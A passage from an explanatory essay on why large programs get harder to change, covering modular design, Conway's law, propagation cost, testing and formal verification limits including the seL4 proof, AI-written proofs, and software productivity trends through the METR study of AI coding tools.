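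Parnas argued from an example rather than from measurements. A good programmer could write the index program in a week or two, and Parnas chose the five changes himself. A project to translate a small programming language gave him some further support, because the same division into modules worked for several quite different kinds of translator.

### Simon's watchmakers

Ten years earlier, the social scientist Herbert Simon had argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) that many kinds of complex systems consist of parts within parts, such as cells in tissues, departments in firms and chapters in books. He called such systems nearly decomposable. According to Psych Safety's summary, also titled *The Architecture of Complexity*, interactions within a part are stronger than those between parts, so each part behaves almost independently in the short run.

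Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. If the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces, combines ten groups into a larger one, and combines ten of those into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

Suppose the chance of an interruption is *p* each time a watchmaker adds a piece. The average number of attempts needed to add *n* pieces in a row is then

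((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p*

With *p* = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million attempts at adding a piece to finish a 1,000-piece watch. Hora needs about 10.6 attempts for each group of ten, or about 1,170 for the 111 groups in a watch. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon gave a ratio of about 4,000 because he used a rougher calculation, but he didn't want readers to take the number seriously.

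A watch with 10,000 pieces would take Hora about ten times as long as one with 1,000, so his effort per piece would not rise. In Turski's model of software growth, by contrast, the effort of adding a module rises with the square of the program's size. Hora's method shows that a complex system can grow without each addition taking more effort. But programmers usually have to change finished programs and alter modules to make them fit together, and Hora never has to do either.

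### Measuring how far a change can spread

To see whether real programs consist of nearly independent parts, researchers need to measure their dependencies. A design structure matrix is a table with a row and a column for each file. An entry means that the file in the row depends on the file in the column, for example because it calls a function there. Suppose a booking program has four files. The screen file calls the fares file, which calls the dates file, which calls the storage file:

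| | Screen | Fares | Dates | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen** | itself | direct | two steps | three steps |
| **Fares** | – | itself | direct | two steps |
| **Dates** | – | – | itself | direct |
| **Storage** | – | – | – | itself |

Only three of the dependencies are direct, but a change to the storage file could also affect the fares and the screen through the files in between. For a large program, a computer finds these indirect dependencies by multiplying matrices. If the matrix *M* has a 1 for each direct dependency and 0 elsewhere, *M*² shows the two-step dependencies and *M*³ the three-step ones.

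The share of cells with an entry is called the propagation cost. Here it is 10 out of 16, so a change to a randomly chosen file could affect an average of 62.5% of the files, including the changed file. If the screen file called the other three directly and they called nothing, there would still be three direct dependencies, but the propagation cost would be only 7 out of 16, or 44%. If a programmer added a call from storage to the screen in the original chain, every file would depend on every other, and the propagation cost would be 100%.

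MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005) used this method in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* to compare Mozilla with the Linux kernel. Mozilla began as Netscape's commercial browser, while developers in many organisations had built Linux. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux. After the 1998 redesign, Mozilla was significantly more modular than before, and more modular than Linux.

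MacCormack and colleagues called their results exploratory, but comparing Mozilla before and after its redesign provides useful evidence. Studies that compare good and bad files have the difficulty that the files may do different jobs, and this comparison avoids much of it. It also shows that programmers can reduce coupling in a large existing program if they set out to do so, which is consistent with Lehman's second law. The measurements don't cover what the redesign cost Netscape or whether later changes took fewer hours.

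A lower propagation cost also doesn't guarantee that a program is easier to change. If each module in Parnas's two designs is one file, the step-by-step design has a propagation cost of 36%, because only the master control calls the other modules. The information-hiding design has a propagation cost of 50%, because most of its modules call line storage directly or indirectly. The step-by-step design therefore scores better, even though it is harder to change. Propagation cost is based on function calls, so it doesn't capture the shared memory format that made the step-by-step design hard to change. It also gives a call to a well-designed interface the same weight as one that relies on another module's inner workings.

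### Conway's law

The difference between Linux and the first Mozilla could come from the way their developers worked together. In 1968, Melvin Conway proposed that an organisation designing a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organisation's communication structure. Brooks later named this idea Conway's law. Conway recalls that *Harvard Business Review* rejected his paper because he hadn't proved its thesis, and that the computing magazine *Datamation* then published it.

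Conway's reason was that any way of organising a team rules out some designs, because the team can't pursue them effectively when "the necessary communication paths do not exist". If two groups never talk, they are unlikely to design parts that depend closely on each other. In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) also criticised managers for treating two people working for a year and a hundred people working for a week as equal resources. The hours are nearly the same, but the two groups would have to organise themselves differently, so by his reasoning they would also produce different designs.

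MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested the law in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* by comparing products that do similar jobs. They expected large, scattered open-source communities to write more modular software than small teams working closely together. Most of the small teams worked for commercial firms, though some of their products later became open source.

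| Type of product | Open-source community | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux, 6,675 files | 7.2% | Solaris, 12,081 files | 22.6% | 3.1 |
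| Operating system | Linux, 1,032 files | 7.2% | XNU, 994 files | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% | 3.8 |

The open-source product had the lower propagation cost in all five categories. The paper's abstract gives differences of up to a factor of eight, but the largest ratio in the paper's results is about six. If the two products in each pair were equally likely to be the more modular one, the open-source product would be more modular in all five categories about 3% of the time.

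The spreadsheet Gnumeric had by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source products. MacCormack and colleagues found that unusually few people had done most of its development. One person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%, whereas the top four contributors to the Apache web server had made less than 25%. This fits Conway's law, but they looked for an explanation only after seeing the high propagation cost. They also suggested that Gnumeric's structure may have limited the number of contributors, which fell from more than 50 at its peak to between 10 and 15, perhaps because newcomers had to understand too much of the program before they could change anything.

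The same doubt applies to the whole comparison. Programmers who sit together may write tangled code because they can easily ask each other how the other parts work, and AI agents that share information freely might do the same. But volunteers may also choose to join projects that are already modular, in which case successful open-source programs would be modular even if open-source development did nothing to make them so. Age could matter too, because the version of MyBooks the researchers studied dated from the early 1990s, before work on GnuCash started, so GnuCash's developers could have learned from earlier products. The researchers also matched products by type and, where they could, by size, but didn't test whether the matched products did the same things.

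Other evidence suggests that communication and design should fit together. MacCormack and colleagues describe a study by Cataldo and colleagues of one software project, in which developers finished tasks faster when the people who talked to each other were the ones whose components depended on each other. In 2008 Nagappan, Murphy and Basili reported that organisational measures predicted faults in Windows Vista. In the telephone switch, the number of developers did not improve fault predictions, but a head count leaves out how people are organised. The Vista result doesn't show that the organisation caused the faults, since difficult parts of a system may need people from more departments.

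Conway's law has exceptions, which Colfer and Baldwin reviewed in 2010. Mozilla looks like one of them. It came from a commercial firm, yet it became more modular than Linux because people deliberately redesigned it. "Law" seems too strong a word, since an organisation's habits make some designs more likely but its members can choose to work against those habits.

### Constant percentages and growing programs

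MacCormack and colleagues noted that in every program they had analysed, propagation cost tended to stay the same or fall as the program grew. Because propagation cost is a percentage, the number of files that a change might affect can still rise. At 7.2%, a change to an average file could reach about 74 files in the smaller version of Linux and about 480 in the larger one, so the number grew about as fast as the kernel. To keep that number level, the percentage would have to halve each time the program doubled in size.

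Most of those files won't need editing after a typical change, but a programmer may still have to consider them or rely on tests to show that nothing has broken. Even a program that is very modular by these measures can therefore take more checking as it grows.

### Changes that cross the boundaries

Modular design is supposed to help with changes that nobody foresaw. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, describe this as "option value", meaning that the owner can improve a part later without having decided in advance what the improvement will be. But this works only if the improvement falls within one module, and designers can base module boundaries only on the changes they expect.

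The information-hiding design of Parnas's index program is better for the changes he listed, but not for every change. For example, users might ask for each printed line to show the page it came from. In the information-hiding design, a programmer would have to change the input module to read the page numbers, line storage to keep them and the output module to print them. The shifting module would also need a change if it couldn't report which original line a shifted line came from. The step-by-step design would need changes only to the input and output modules, because the output module can already read each original line number from a shared table.

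Some requirements affect many modules however the designers divide the program. Suppose some lines in the index become confidential. The line storage module could check whether the current user may read a line, but the modules that call it would then have to pass it the user's identity.

Speed can also conflict with modular boundaries. Parnas warned that his design would run much more slowly if every request for a character needed a full function call. He suggested a tool that would copy the function's instructions to wherever it was used, which modern compilers do routinely. Other speedups still require one module to use details of another. MacCormack and colleagues thought commercial teams often made such adjustments, but found little evidence on how much modularity reduces performance. They suspected that many designs are inefficient enough to be improved in both modularity and performance.

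An interface can also be too restrictive. Parnas had specified the order in which the shifting module would supply the shifted lines. He later realised that this ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start, which would have left the alphabetising module with nothing to do. He made this design error, as he called it, in a tiny program in a paper about how to avoid such mistakes.

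### Where the cost of change goes

When forty modules of a booking system share one date module, they don't need editing for a new storage format. If the company starts selling flights abroad, however, the date module may need to handle time zones, and all forty modules may have to supply one. If a share *f* of changes to the date module alter its interface, and *n* other modules use it, the average number of modules to edit per change is

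1 + *f*·*n*

| Modules that use dates | Average edits if 5% of changes alter the interface | Average edits if 1% do | Edits per format change if every module reads the stored date directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 1.4 | 40 |
| 400 | 21 | 5 | 400 |
| 4,000 | 201 | 41 | 4,000 |

Information hiding greatly reduces the average work per change in programs of every size, but that average still rises as a program grows. It would stay level only if changes to the interface became rarer in proportion to the number of modules that use it.

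Such changes may well become rarer, because programmers avoid changing an interface that thousands of files rely on. But the need for them remains. Programmers may work around the old interface, or add a new one beside it and maintain both. Sturtevant (2013), in *Technical Debt in Large Systems*, lists "architectural lock-in" among the difficulties of large systems. Organisations can get locked in too. MacCormack and colleagues cite Henderson and Clark's study of companies that made photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips. Each new generation of equipment changed how the components fitted together, and each time the leading firm lost its position because its teams and routines still reflected the old design.

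Modularity can stop changes within a module from becoming harder, but it moves much of the remaining difficulty to the interfaces between modules. A program therefore benefits more when fewer of its changes cross those interfaces. Changes to the telephone switch's software increasingly involved multiple files, perhaps partly because requests no longer fitted the original module boundaries. Programmers can redraw the boundaries, as they did in Mozilla, but they again have to guess which changes will come next.

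## The seL4 kernel and the cost of testing and proof

A programmer who changes one file in the Linux kernel could affect hundreds of others, and has to check whether any of them broke. Tests can show that a program works in the cases tried. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, can cover every case. With either method, the work of checking can grow faster than the program, and even a designer with perfect memory would have to do it.

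### How states multiply

A program's state is everything it has stored at one moment. Suppose a program has ten components, each with ten possible states, and any state of one can occur with any state of the others. The program then has 10^10 possible states, and a computer that checks a million per second can check them all in under three hours. Doubling the number of components to twenty raises the number of states to 10^20, which the same computer would need about three million years to check.

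Researchers call this state explosion. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes it as a basic limit on tools that verify programs by exploring their states. If the ten components are interchangeable, a tool only needs to consider how many are in each state, which reduces the number of cases to 92,378. But if they form a ring, the number falls only about tenfold, and if they all differ, it doesn't fall at all. Donaldson doubts that AI will help much, because even a clever language model can't make a program's state space smaller.

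### What failure-free running can show

Testers can run a program under realistic conditions and count its failures instead of exploring its states. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that this can't establish the very low failure rates that aircraft controls need. If a program fails once in 10^9 hours, one copy would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing. Their example was stricter, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, ten copies would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

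Testers need a very long run without failures to show that failures are very rare. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Because e^(−3) is about 5%, ruling out a rate above 10^−9 per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure. At the same confidence level, one failure-free year rules out only rates above about one failure in 2,900 hours.

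Testing still takes too long when faults are repaired as they are found. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. On that curve, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need 23 repairs to reach the required rate, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

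Separate teams could also write their own versions of the same program, to be used as backups for each other. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10^10 hours. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that no feasible experiment could confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Using two copies of one language model to write the versions would probably be a poor choice, since they are likely to make similar mistakes.

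These limits apply to a hundred-line program as much as to a million-line one, so they are not a case of the complexity brake. They also depend on how many copies a tester can afford to run. Butler and Finelli assumed the number would rarely exceed ten, because the equipment was expensive. In their example, a million simulated copies would take about 14 months on average to produce the first failure. However, the simulated inputs would have to resemble those of real flights, and testers would need a way to tell whether each output was right.

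### Faults that need few conditions

Most programs don't need to be as reliable as flight controls, and most faults are easier to find than the number of joint states suggests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reported in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that failures in many kinds of software came from combinations of only a few conditions. According to NIST, the US standards institute, most failures were caused by one or two parameters, and progressively fewer by three or more. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had not yet seen a fault that took seven parameters to trigger.

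If no fault needs more than two parameters, testers only have to try every pair of values. Take a program that runs on Windows or Linux, on Intel or AMD processors, and with an old or a new network protocol. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Operating system | Processor | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windows | Intel | Old |
| 2 | Windows | AMD | New |
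| 3 | Linux | Intel | New |
| 4 | Linux | AMD | Old |

The saving becomes enormous for larger programs. Ten components with ten states each form 45 pairs of components, and each pair has 100 combinations of states, for a total of 4,500. A random test has a 1% chance of including any particular one of these, so N random tests miss an average of 4,500 × 0.99^N. At N = 837 the average falls below one, so at least one set of 837 tests must miss none. In general, for k components with v states each, N tests are enough if

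½·k·(k − 1)·v²·(1 − 1/v²)^N < 1

Taking logarithms shows that N grows only with the logarithm of k. The same reasoning works for groups of six components:

| Components | Joint states | Tests that are enough for all pairs | Tests that are enough for all groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | 840 | 19 million |
| 20 | 10^20 | 980 | 24 million |
| 40 | 10^40 | 1,120 | 29 million |

The number of tests needed therefore depends much more on how many components must interact to cause a fault than on how many components the program has. This is good evidence that state explosion need not make ordinary testing impractical as a program grows.

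However, Kuhn and colleagues limited their claim to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, and an operating system's often does. They also counted only faults that somebody had noticed. A fault that needs eight rare conditions might go unnoticed for years, though for the same reason it would seldom trouble anyone. Somebody still has to work out the correct result of each test.

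### SQLite's tests

SQLite, a small database engine that programmers build into other software, is very heavily tested. In 2023 it had about 155,800 lines of product code and 590 times as much test code.

That ratio greatly exaggerates the work involved. According to SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* (2016), 90.5 million of the 91.6 million lines of test code were scripts for a single kind of test, which sends millions of queries to SQLite and other database engines and compares the answers. The other tests had about nine times as many lines as the product code.

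There is also no sign in SQLite's history that tests must grow faster than the code. SQLite's developers reported a ratio of test code to product code of 745 in 2017. The ratio fell because the product code grew by 27% over the next six years while the test code hardly grew. The test suite they use to cover every branch of the core code has grown by 39% since 2016, about as much as the product code.

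Tests cover every branch when they take each yes-or-no decision both ways, even if they don't try every combination. For McCabe's program of 25 consecutive `if` statements, two tests could cover every branch and leave almost all of the 33.5 million paths untried. Tests covered every branch of SQLite's core, but fuzzers, which are programs that generate huge numbers of strange inputs, still found crashes and wrong answers. The better fuzzers keep and vary any input that makes the tested program do something new.

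SQLite's developers now use most of their testing computers' time for fuzzing. One of their fuzzers tries about 500 million cases a day. Fuzzing uses machine time instead of human time, so the developers can do much more checking without slowing down their own work. Before saving a change, they typically run only about 300,000 of their tests, which takes a few minutes, and leave the full set for releases.

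### The proof of seL4

A proof can cover all of a program's states without listing them, just as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even doesn't have to try every pair. The best-known large example is the proof of the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel contains only the parts of an operating system that need full control of the hardware. Other parts, such as device drivers, run outside it as ordinary programs.

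In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. If their assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, whatever the programs running on it do. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The proof covered only single-processor computers, because proofs about work done in parallel are much harder.

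Researchers later removed some of these assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the kernel's binary code, which the processor runs, matches the C code. According to seL4's website, the proofs for two processor families now also show that the kernel enforces permissions to change and read data.

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The researchers wrote about 165,000 lines of proof by hand for Isabelle, the program that checked it, and libraries and generated proofs brought the total to 200,000. The proof took about 20 person-years. Of those, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the 11 specific to seL4 were five times the effort of building the kernel. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

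Students' use of the kernel and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple mistakes, such as typos, but many of those could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

Much of the proof concerned invariants, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that the forward and backward links in a doubly linked list always agree. The researchers had to show that no kernel operation breaks such a list, including operations that have nothing to do with lists. They proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the first and larger of the proof's two stages.

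Invariants can make proof harder as a program grows. Suppose each operation adds one invariant, and every operation has to preserve every invariant. Then n operations require n² small proofs. The 11th operation adds 21 proofs, and the 101st adds 201. Many of these proofs are easy because the operation doesn't touch the data the invariant describes, and software can often complete them automatically.

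### What later changes cost

Klein and colleagues also reported how much work it took to repair the proof after changes to the kernel. This is unusually good evidence of the effort that changes require, because it includes the working time for particular changes to one system.

| Change | Effect on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
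| A call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 37% added and 12% modified | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities, single-use permissions to answer a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The reply capabilities took so much work to verify because they broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. Other code could create and delete permissions only under strict conditions, but the new feature did both in the middle of sending a message. Some of the conditions the researchers needed turned out to be false, so they had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The work required for a change therefore depended much more on its coupling with the rest of the kernel than on its number of lines.

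In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verification would fail in practice, because real programs keep changing and there was no reason to think a modified program would be easier to verify than the original. Donaldson takes this argument seriously, but the seL4 figures contradict its strongest form. Even verifying the reply capabilities took only 17% of the effort of the original proof. Verification also removes one of the most common reasons to change a program, the need to fix code that departs from its specification.

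These changes came early in the life of a small kernel that its designers had planned with proof in mind. The changes don't show whether the same change would have taken more effort ten years later.

### Proof size and the length of the statement

*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) analysed the proofs of seL4 and two other large verification projects for early signs of how large a proof would become. It found that the size of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) found that effort grew in proportion to lines of proof. Together, these results suggest that a statement twice as long takes about four times the work to prove.

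Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, finds this quadratic relationship intuitive. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), he argues that the work of proof depends on how much state can affect a piece of code and how much other code can change that state. His figures for whole systems fit less well. seL4's specification is about three times as long as that of SeKVM, another verified system, and its proof is about seven times as long, which is close to the square of three. But CertiKOS has a shorter specification than SeKVM and four times as much proof.

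The largest change to seL4 added 37% to the code, and verifying it took about 32% of the time already spent on verification. If verification time had grown with the square of code size, it would have taken about 88%. This is a single case, and code size is not the same as the length of a statement, but it is another reason not to treat the quadratic relationship as a law.

Dividing a program into modules could avoid quadratic growth in effort. If a specification of S lines takes S² effort, k equal parts take k·(S/k)², or S²/k. A 5,000-line specification in ten parts would then take a tenth of the effort. If the parts stay at 500 lines as the system grows, the total effort grows only in proportion to the system's size. Heiser calls this calculation greatly oversimplified, because the parts need extra specifications for their interfaces, and somebody has to prove that they work together.

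He also doubts that it would help with seL4, where almost everything is connected to everything else. The designers moved whatever they could out of the kernel, so seL4 is close to a worst case. Engineers could verify a driver or a file system separately, relying on the existing proofs about the kernel. A large system built this way might need quadratic effort only for a small core.

Automatic tools reduce the amount of proof people must write, but they have their own problems as code grows. Amazon Web Services uses Dafny, a language whose tools search for proofs automatically. Donaldson reports that small, apparently unrelated edits have caused code there to fail verification. Amazon engineers on one project said this problem grew with the code until it delayed releases.

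### Proofs written by language models

Language models suit proof writing because a proof is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. A model can propose a hundred wrong proofs without harm, since the checker rejects them. Donaldson thinks the best models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement. He used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof language he had never used.

*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that an AI agent translated two written proofs into Isabelle, producing 1,938 lines for $139 and 2,071 lines for $140. At that rate, about 7 cents a line, the 165,000 handwritten lines of the seL4 proof would cost about $12,000.

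The $140 figure is far too low as an estimate for a new kernel. The agent started from finished arguments, while the seL4 team had to discover the invariants and often change the kernel as well. The figure also leaves out the time of the people who reviewed the work, which the paper describes as hard to quantify. Larger proofs also take longer to check, and an agent that works by trial and error has to wait for each attempt. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, a 2026 paper that uses seL4 as its main test, reports that a single step in one part of the kernel's proof can take more than a minute.

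Other work has tested models on proofs about real software. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents AutoReal, which writes a complete Isabelle proof when given a theorem from seL4 and the definitions and earlier results around it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, did better than systems built specially for the proof language Coq. These results suggest that writing proofs is becoming much less work. But a model given a theorem from seL4 starts with a great deal of help, because people have already decided what to prove and found the invariants that make it provable.

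Cheaper proofs also don't stop proof length from growing with the square of specification length, where it does. If the price of a line of proof falls a hundredfold, the same budget then pays for a specification only ten times as long. That would still be a large gain, and repairing old proofs automatically might be worth even more. Donaldson expects this to make frequent changes to verified software practical. He and his colleagues have begun Keystone, a project to build verified software for running language models, which should be a better test than proofs of existing theorems.

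### Stating the right specification

A proof checker can't determine whether a specification matches what people want. Heiser gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. Someone might specify that the result has the same length as the original and is in increasing order. A function that turns any three numbers into 0, 1, 2 meets that specification. Requiring every number in the result to come from the original list is better, but it still lets the function turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification also has to require each number to appear as often in the result as in the original.

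The specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines, so it is long enough to contain mistakes. The researchers made about 300 changes to it while proving that the kernel's detailed design matched it. About half of all the changes they made at that stage concerned faults in the algorithms or the design. A proof can reveal where the specification contradicts the design, but not where both are wrong in the same way. One remedy is to prove that the specification has a simpler property, such as that no program can change data without permission. People can check a short statement of such a property more easily than the full specification.

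Some programs have short specifications. Donaldson chose software for running language models partly because a mathematical function defines the correct output, however complicated the fast version of the program becomes. A payroll program needs a long specification because it has to contain all the tax rules. An AI system could draft that specification and look for gaps or contradictions, but it would need another source to learn what the firm and the tax authorities meant.

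Specifications also go out of date. Even with a complete proof of the telephone switch's original software, the company would have had to change the specification, the code and the proof to support mobile phones.

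## Programmer productivity since the 1968 software crisis

If large programs everywhere get harder to change, programmers should produce less useful software per hour over the decades, unless better languages and tools compensate. Complaints that software was late and unreliable go back at least to October 1968, when the NATO Science Committee held a conference on "software engineering" in Garmisch, Germany.

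### Complaints at the Garmisch conference

More than fifty people from eleven countries attended the 1968 conference on software engineering, including computer makers, users and university teachers. The main problems listed in the conference report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), included programs that weren't reliable enough for the jobs society was starting to give them and large projects that had difficulty meeting their schedules and specifications. A programming book from Manning quotes one participant, J. W. Graham, comparing software development to building a whole aeroplane, pushing it off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again. Edsger Dijkstra distinguished maintenance that adapts a program to a changing problem, which is the main subject of Lehman's laws, from maintenance that only corrects blunders.

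Participants at the 1968 NATO conference relied largely on their own experience as evidence. Naur and Randell compiled the conference report mainly from participants' papers and records of the discussions, and warned that it tended to underemphasize the field's achievements. Because the participants had met to discuss failures, their accounts focused on them and can't show whether programmers were becoming less productive.

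*Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) summarises the standard account, in which the participants were shocked to find that they all had the same troubles and agreed that there was a "software crisis". Hellige (2006) argues that the organisers' side greatly exaggerated the crisis while offering recipes for solving it. Both accounts could be partly right, since people promoting a remedy may also have a real problem.

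### Four ways to count output

Productivity is output divided by input. Hours of work are a reasonable measure of input, but there is no good measure of output.

Lines of code can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a programmer writes the same reporting program first in a low-level language and then in a better one that needs a fifth as many lines:

| | Low-level language | Better language |
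|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 2,000 | 400 |
| Days spent writing code | 20 | 4 |
| Days spent on design, testing and documentation | 20 | 16 |
| Total days | 40 | 20 |
| Lines per day | 50 | 20 |
| Programs per year of 240 working days | 6 | 12 |

The better language doubles the programmer's useful output, but the programmer writes 60% fewer lines of code per day because design and testing now make up most of the work.

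Function points avoid this problem by counting what users can see, such as input screens, printed reports and stored files, with more points for complicated ones. Both versions of the reporting program have the same number of points. But two route planners with the same screens can also have the same number, even if one finds much better routes.

A quality-adjusted price index tracks the price of a fixed amount of software capability. If a word processor still costs $100 but statisticians judge the new version 10% better, the adjusted price falls by about 9%. However, prices depend not only on productivity but also on profits and on how many customers share the development cost. Programs that a firm writes for itself have no market price, so the US Bureau of Economic Analysis long estimated one from programmers' pay and other costs. It assumed that productivity stayed the same, so the resulting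 index can't reveal productivity gains.

Completed projects are easy to count, but a firm can double the number by cutting each project in half.

### Productivity in project databases

The most detailed long series comes from Finland. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* (Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2005) analysed 602 projects from 1978 to 2003. Companies submitted the data in return for a discount on access to the database, so the projects are not a random sample. The company that ran the database changed its function-point rules in 1995 and recounted the older projects, so the figures are at least comparable over time.

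Projects from 1978 to 1994 produced an average of 0.177 function points per hour, and those from 1997 onwards produced 0.233. At those rates, a program of 100 function points would have taken about 565 hours in the first period and 430 in the second. If the typical projects in the two groups were 10 to 14 years apart, productivity rose by roughly 20% to 30% per decade.

Premraj and colleagues then adjusted for the mix of industries, because banks and insurers were the least productive sectors and supplied a growing share of the projects. Productivity improved until the early 1990s, got worse until about 1997, then improved slowly and levelled out. They had few projects from before the late 1980s, so the early part of the trend is uncertain.

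Other databases are less encouraging. *The Variation of Software Development Productivity 1995-2005* (Jiang, Naudé and Comstock, 2007) examined 4,106 projects from an international collection and found that productivity rose and fell irregularly, with no consistent improvement. It attributed this to the growing size and complexity of projects. According to TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015), the estimation company QSM found that productivity in its database had fallen. But QSM's projects had become smaller, and their average duration had dropped from about two years in the early 1980s to ten or eleven months since 1995. Finnish projects shrank too, so growing projects can't be the general explanation for weak productivity growth.

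Capers Jones, an American consultant, published function-point figures for thousands of projects over several decades. Much of his data came from clients in confidence, so outsiders can't check it. For some projects he also estimated function points from lines of code, using a standard conversion rate for each language. If the conversion counts one line of COBOL as three lines of assembly language, switching to COBOL can appear to raise productivity even if nobody has measured what the programs do. His figures are therefore weak evidence for any particular rate of productivity growth.

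These sources disagree on the trend, suggesting anything from a decline to gains of 20% to 30% per decade. They are also poor evidence about the complexity brake, because most of the projects may not have involved changing an old system. About 93% of the projects in the Finnish data were new developments.

In the Finnish data, effort rose with project size to the power of 0.96, so a project with twice as many function points took about 1.95 times as many hours. The exponent was not clearly different from 1. In the cost model COCOMO II, by contrast, effort rises faster than size for a project with average ratings.

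### Reuse and Brooks's tenfold forecast

Brooks predicted in 1986 that no single advance in technology or management would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. A tenfold gain in ten years requires growth of 26% a year. At 30% per decade, or 2.7% a year, it would take almost ninety years.

The Finnish series shows no tenfold gain by 1996, so Brooks seems to have been right about productivity. If most firms had adopted a tool that made them ten times as productive, the average would have jumped. However, an average can't isolate the effect of one tool, and a few firms may have done far better.

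People have much more software now than in 1986, probably in large part because programmers reuse code. For example, a booking program might take a firm 1,000 days to write from scratch. If libraries (collections of ready-made code) supply 60% of its functions, and fitting them in takes a tenth of the time writing them would, the program takes 400 + 60 = 460 days. The firm gets 2.2 times as much software per day, although its programmers write new code no faster than before. If a researcher counted only the functions the firm wrote itself, productivity would appear to have fallen by 13%.

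Packaged software is a more extreme case. Brooks pointed out in the same essay that having *n* copies of a program in use in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Brian Randell, one of the editors of the Garmisch report, recalls that the packaged-software industry, which he calls very successful, did not yet exist in 1968. But he adds that some large systems written for a single customer still have problems much like those of 1968. Project databases mostly leave out the gain from packages, because a firm that buys a program has no project to report.

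Better languages also let programmers write less code. Much of the fivefold gain that Brooks reported for high-level languages probably came before the Finnish records begin. The project databases don't separate the effects of better languages, reuse, and faster writing of new code.

### Two trials of AI coding tools

AI tools write new code directly, so they could speed up the work that libraries don't cover. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this on large, mature programs in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the study had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged ten years of age and 1.1 million lines of code. The developers completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed,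 they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Developers' own estimates of how much time they lose to technical debt may also be inaccurate.

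Becker and colleagues found some evidence for several causes of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They said the AI did worse in large, complex code and lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The slowdown was also greater on tasks developers knew well, so part of the reason may be that the AI was of little use to people who already understood the code. But with only 16 developers, the trial couldn't separate these causes reliably.

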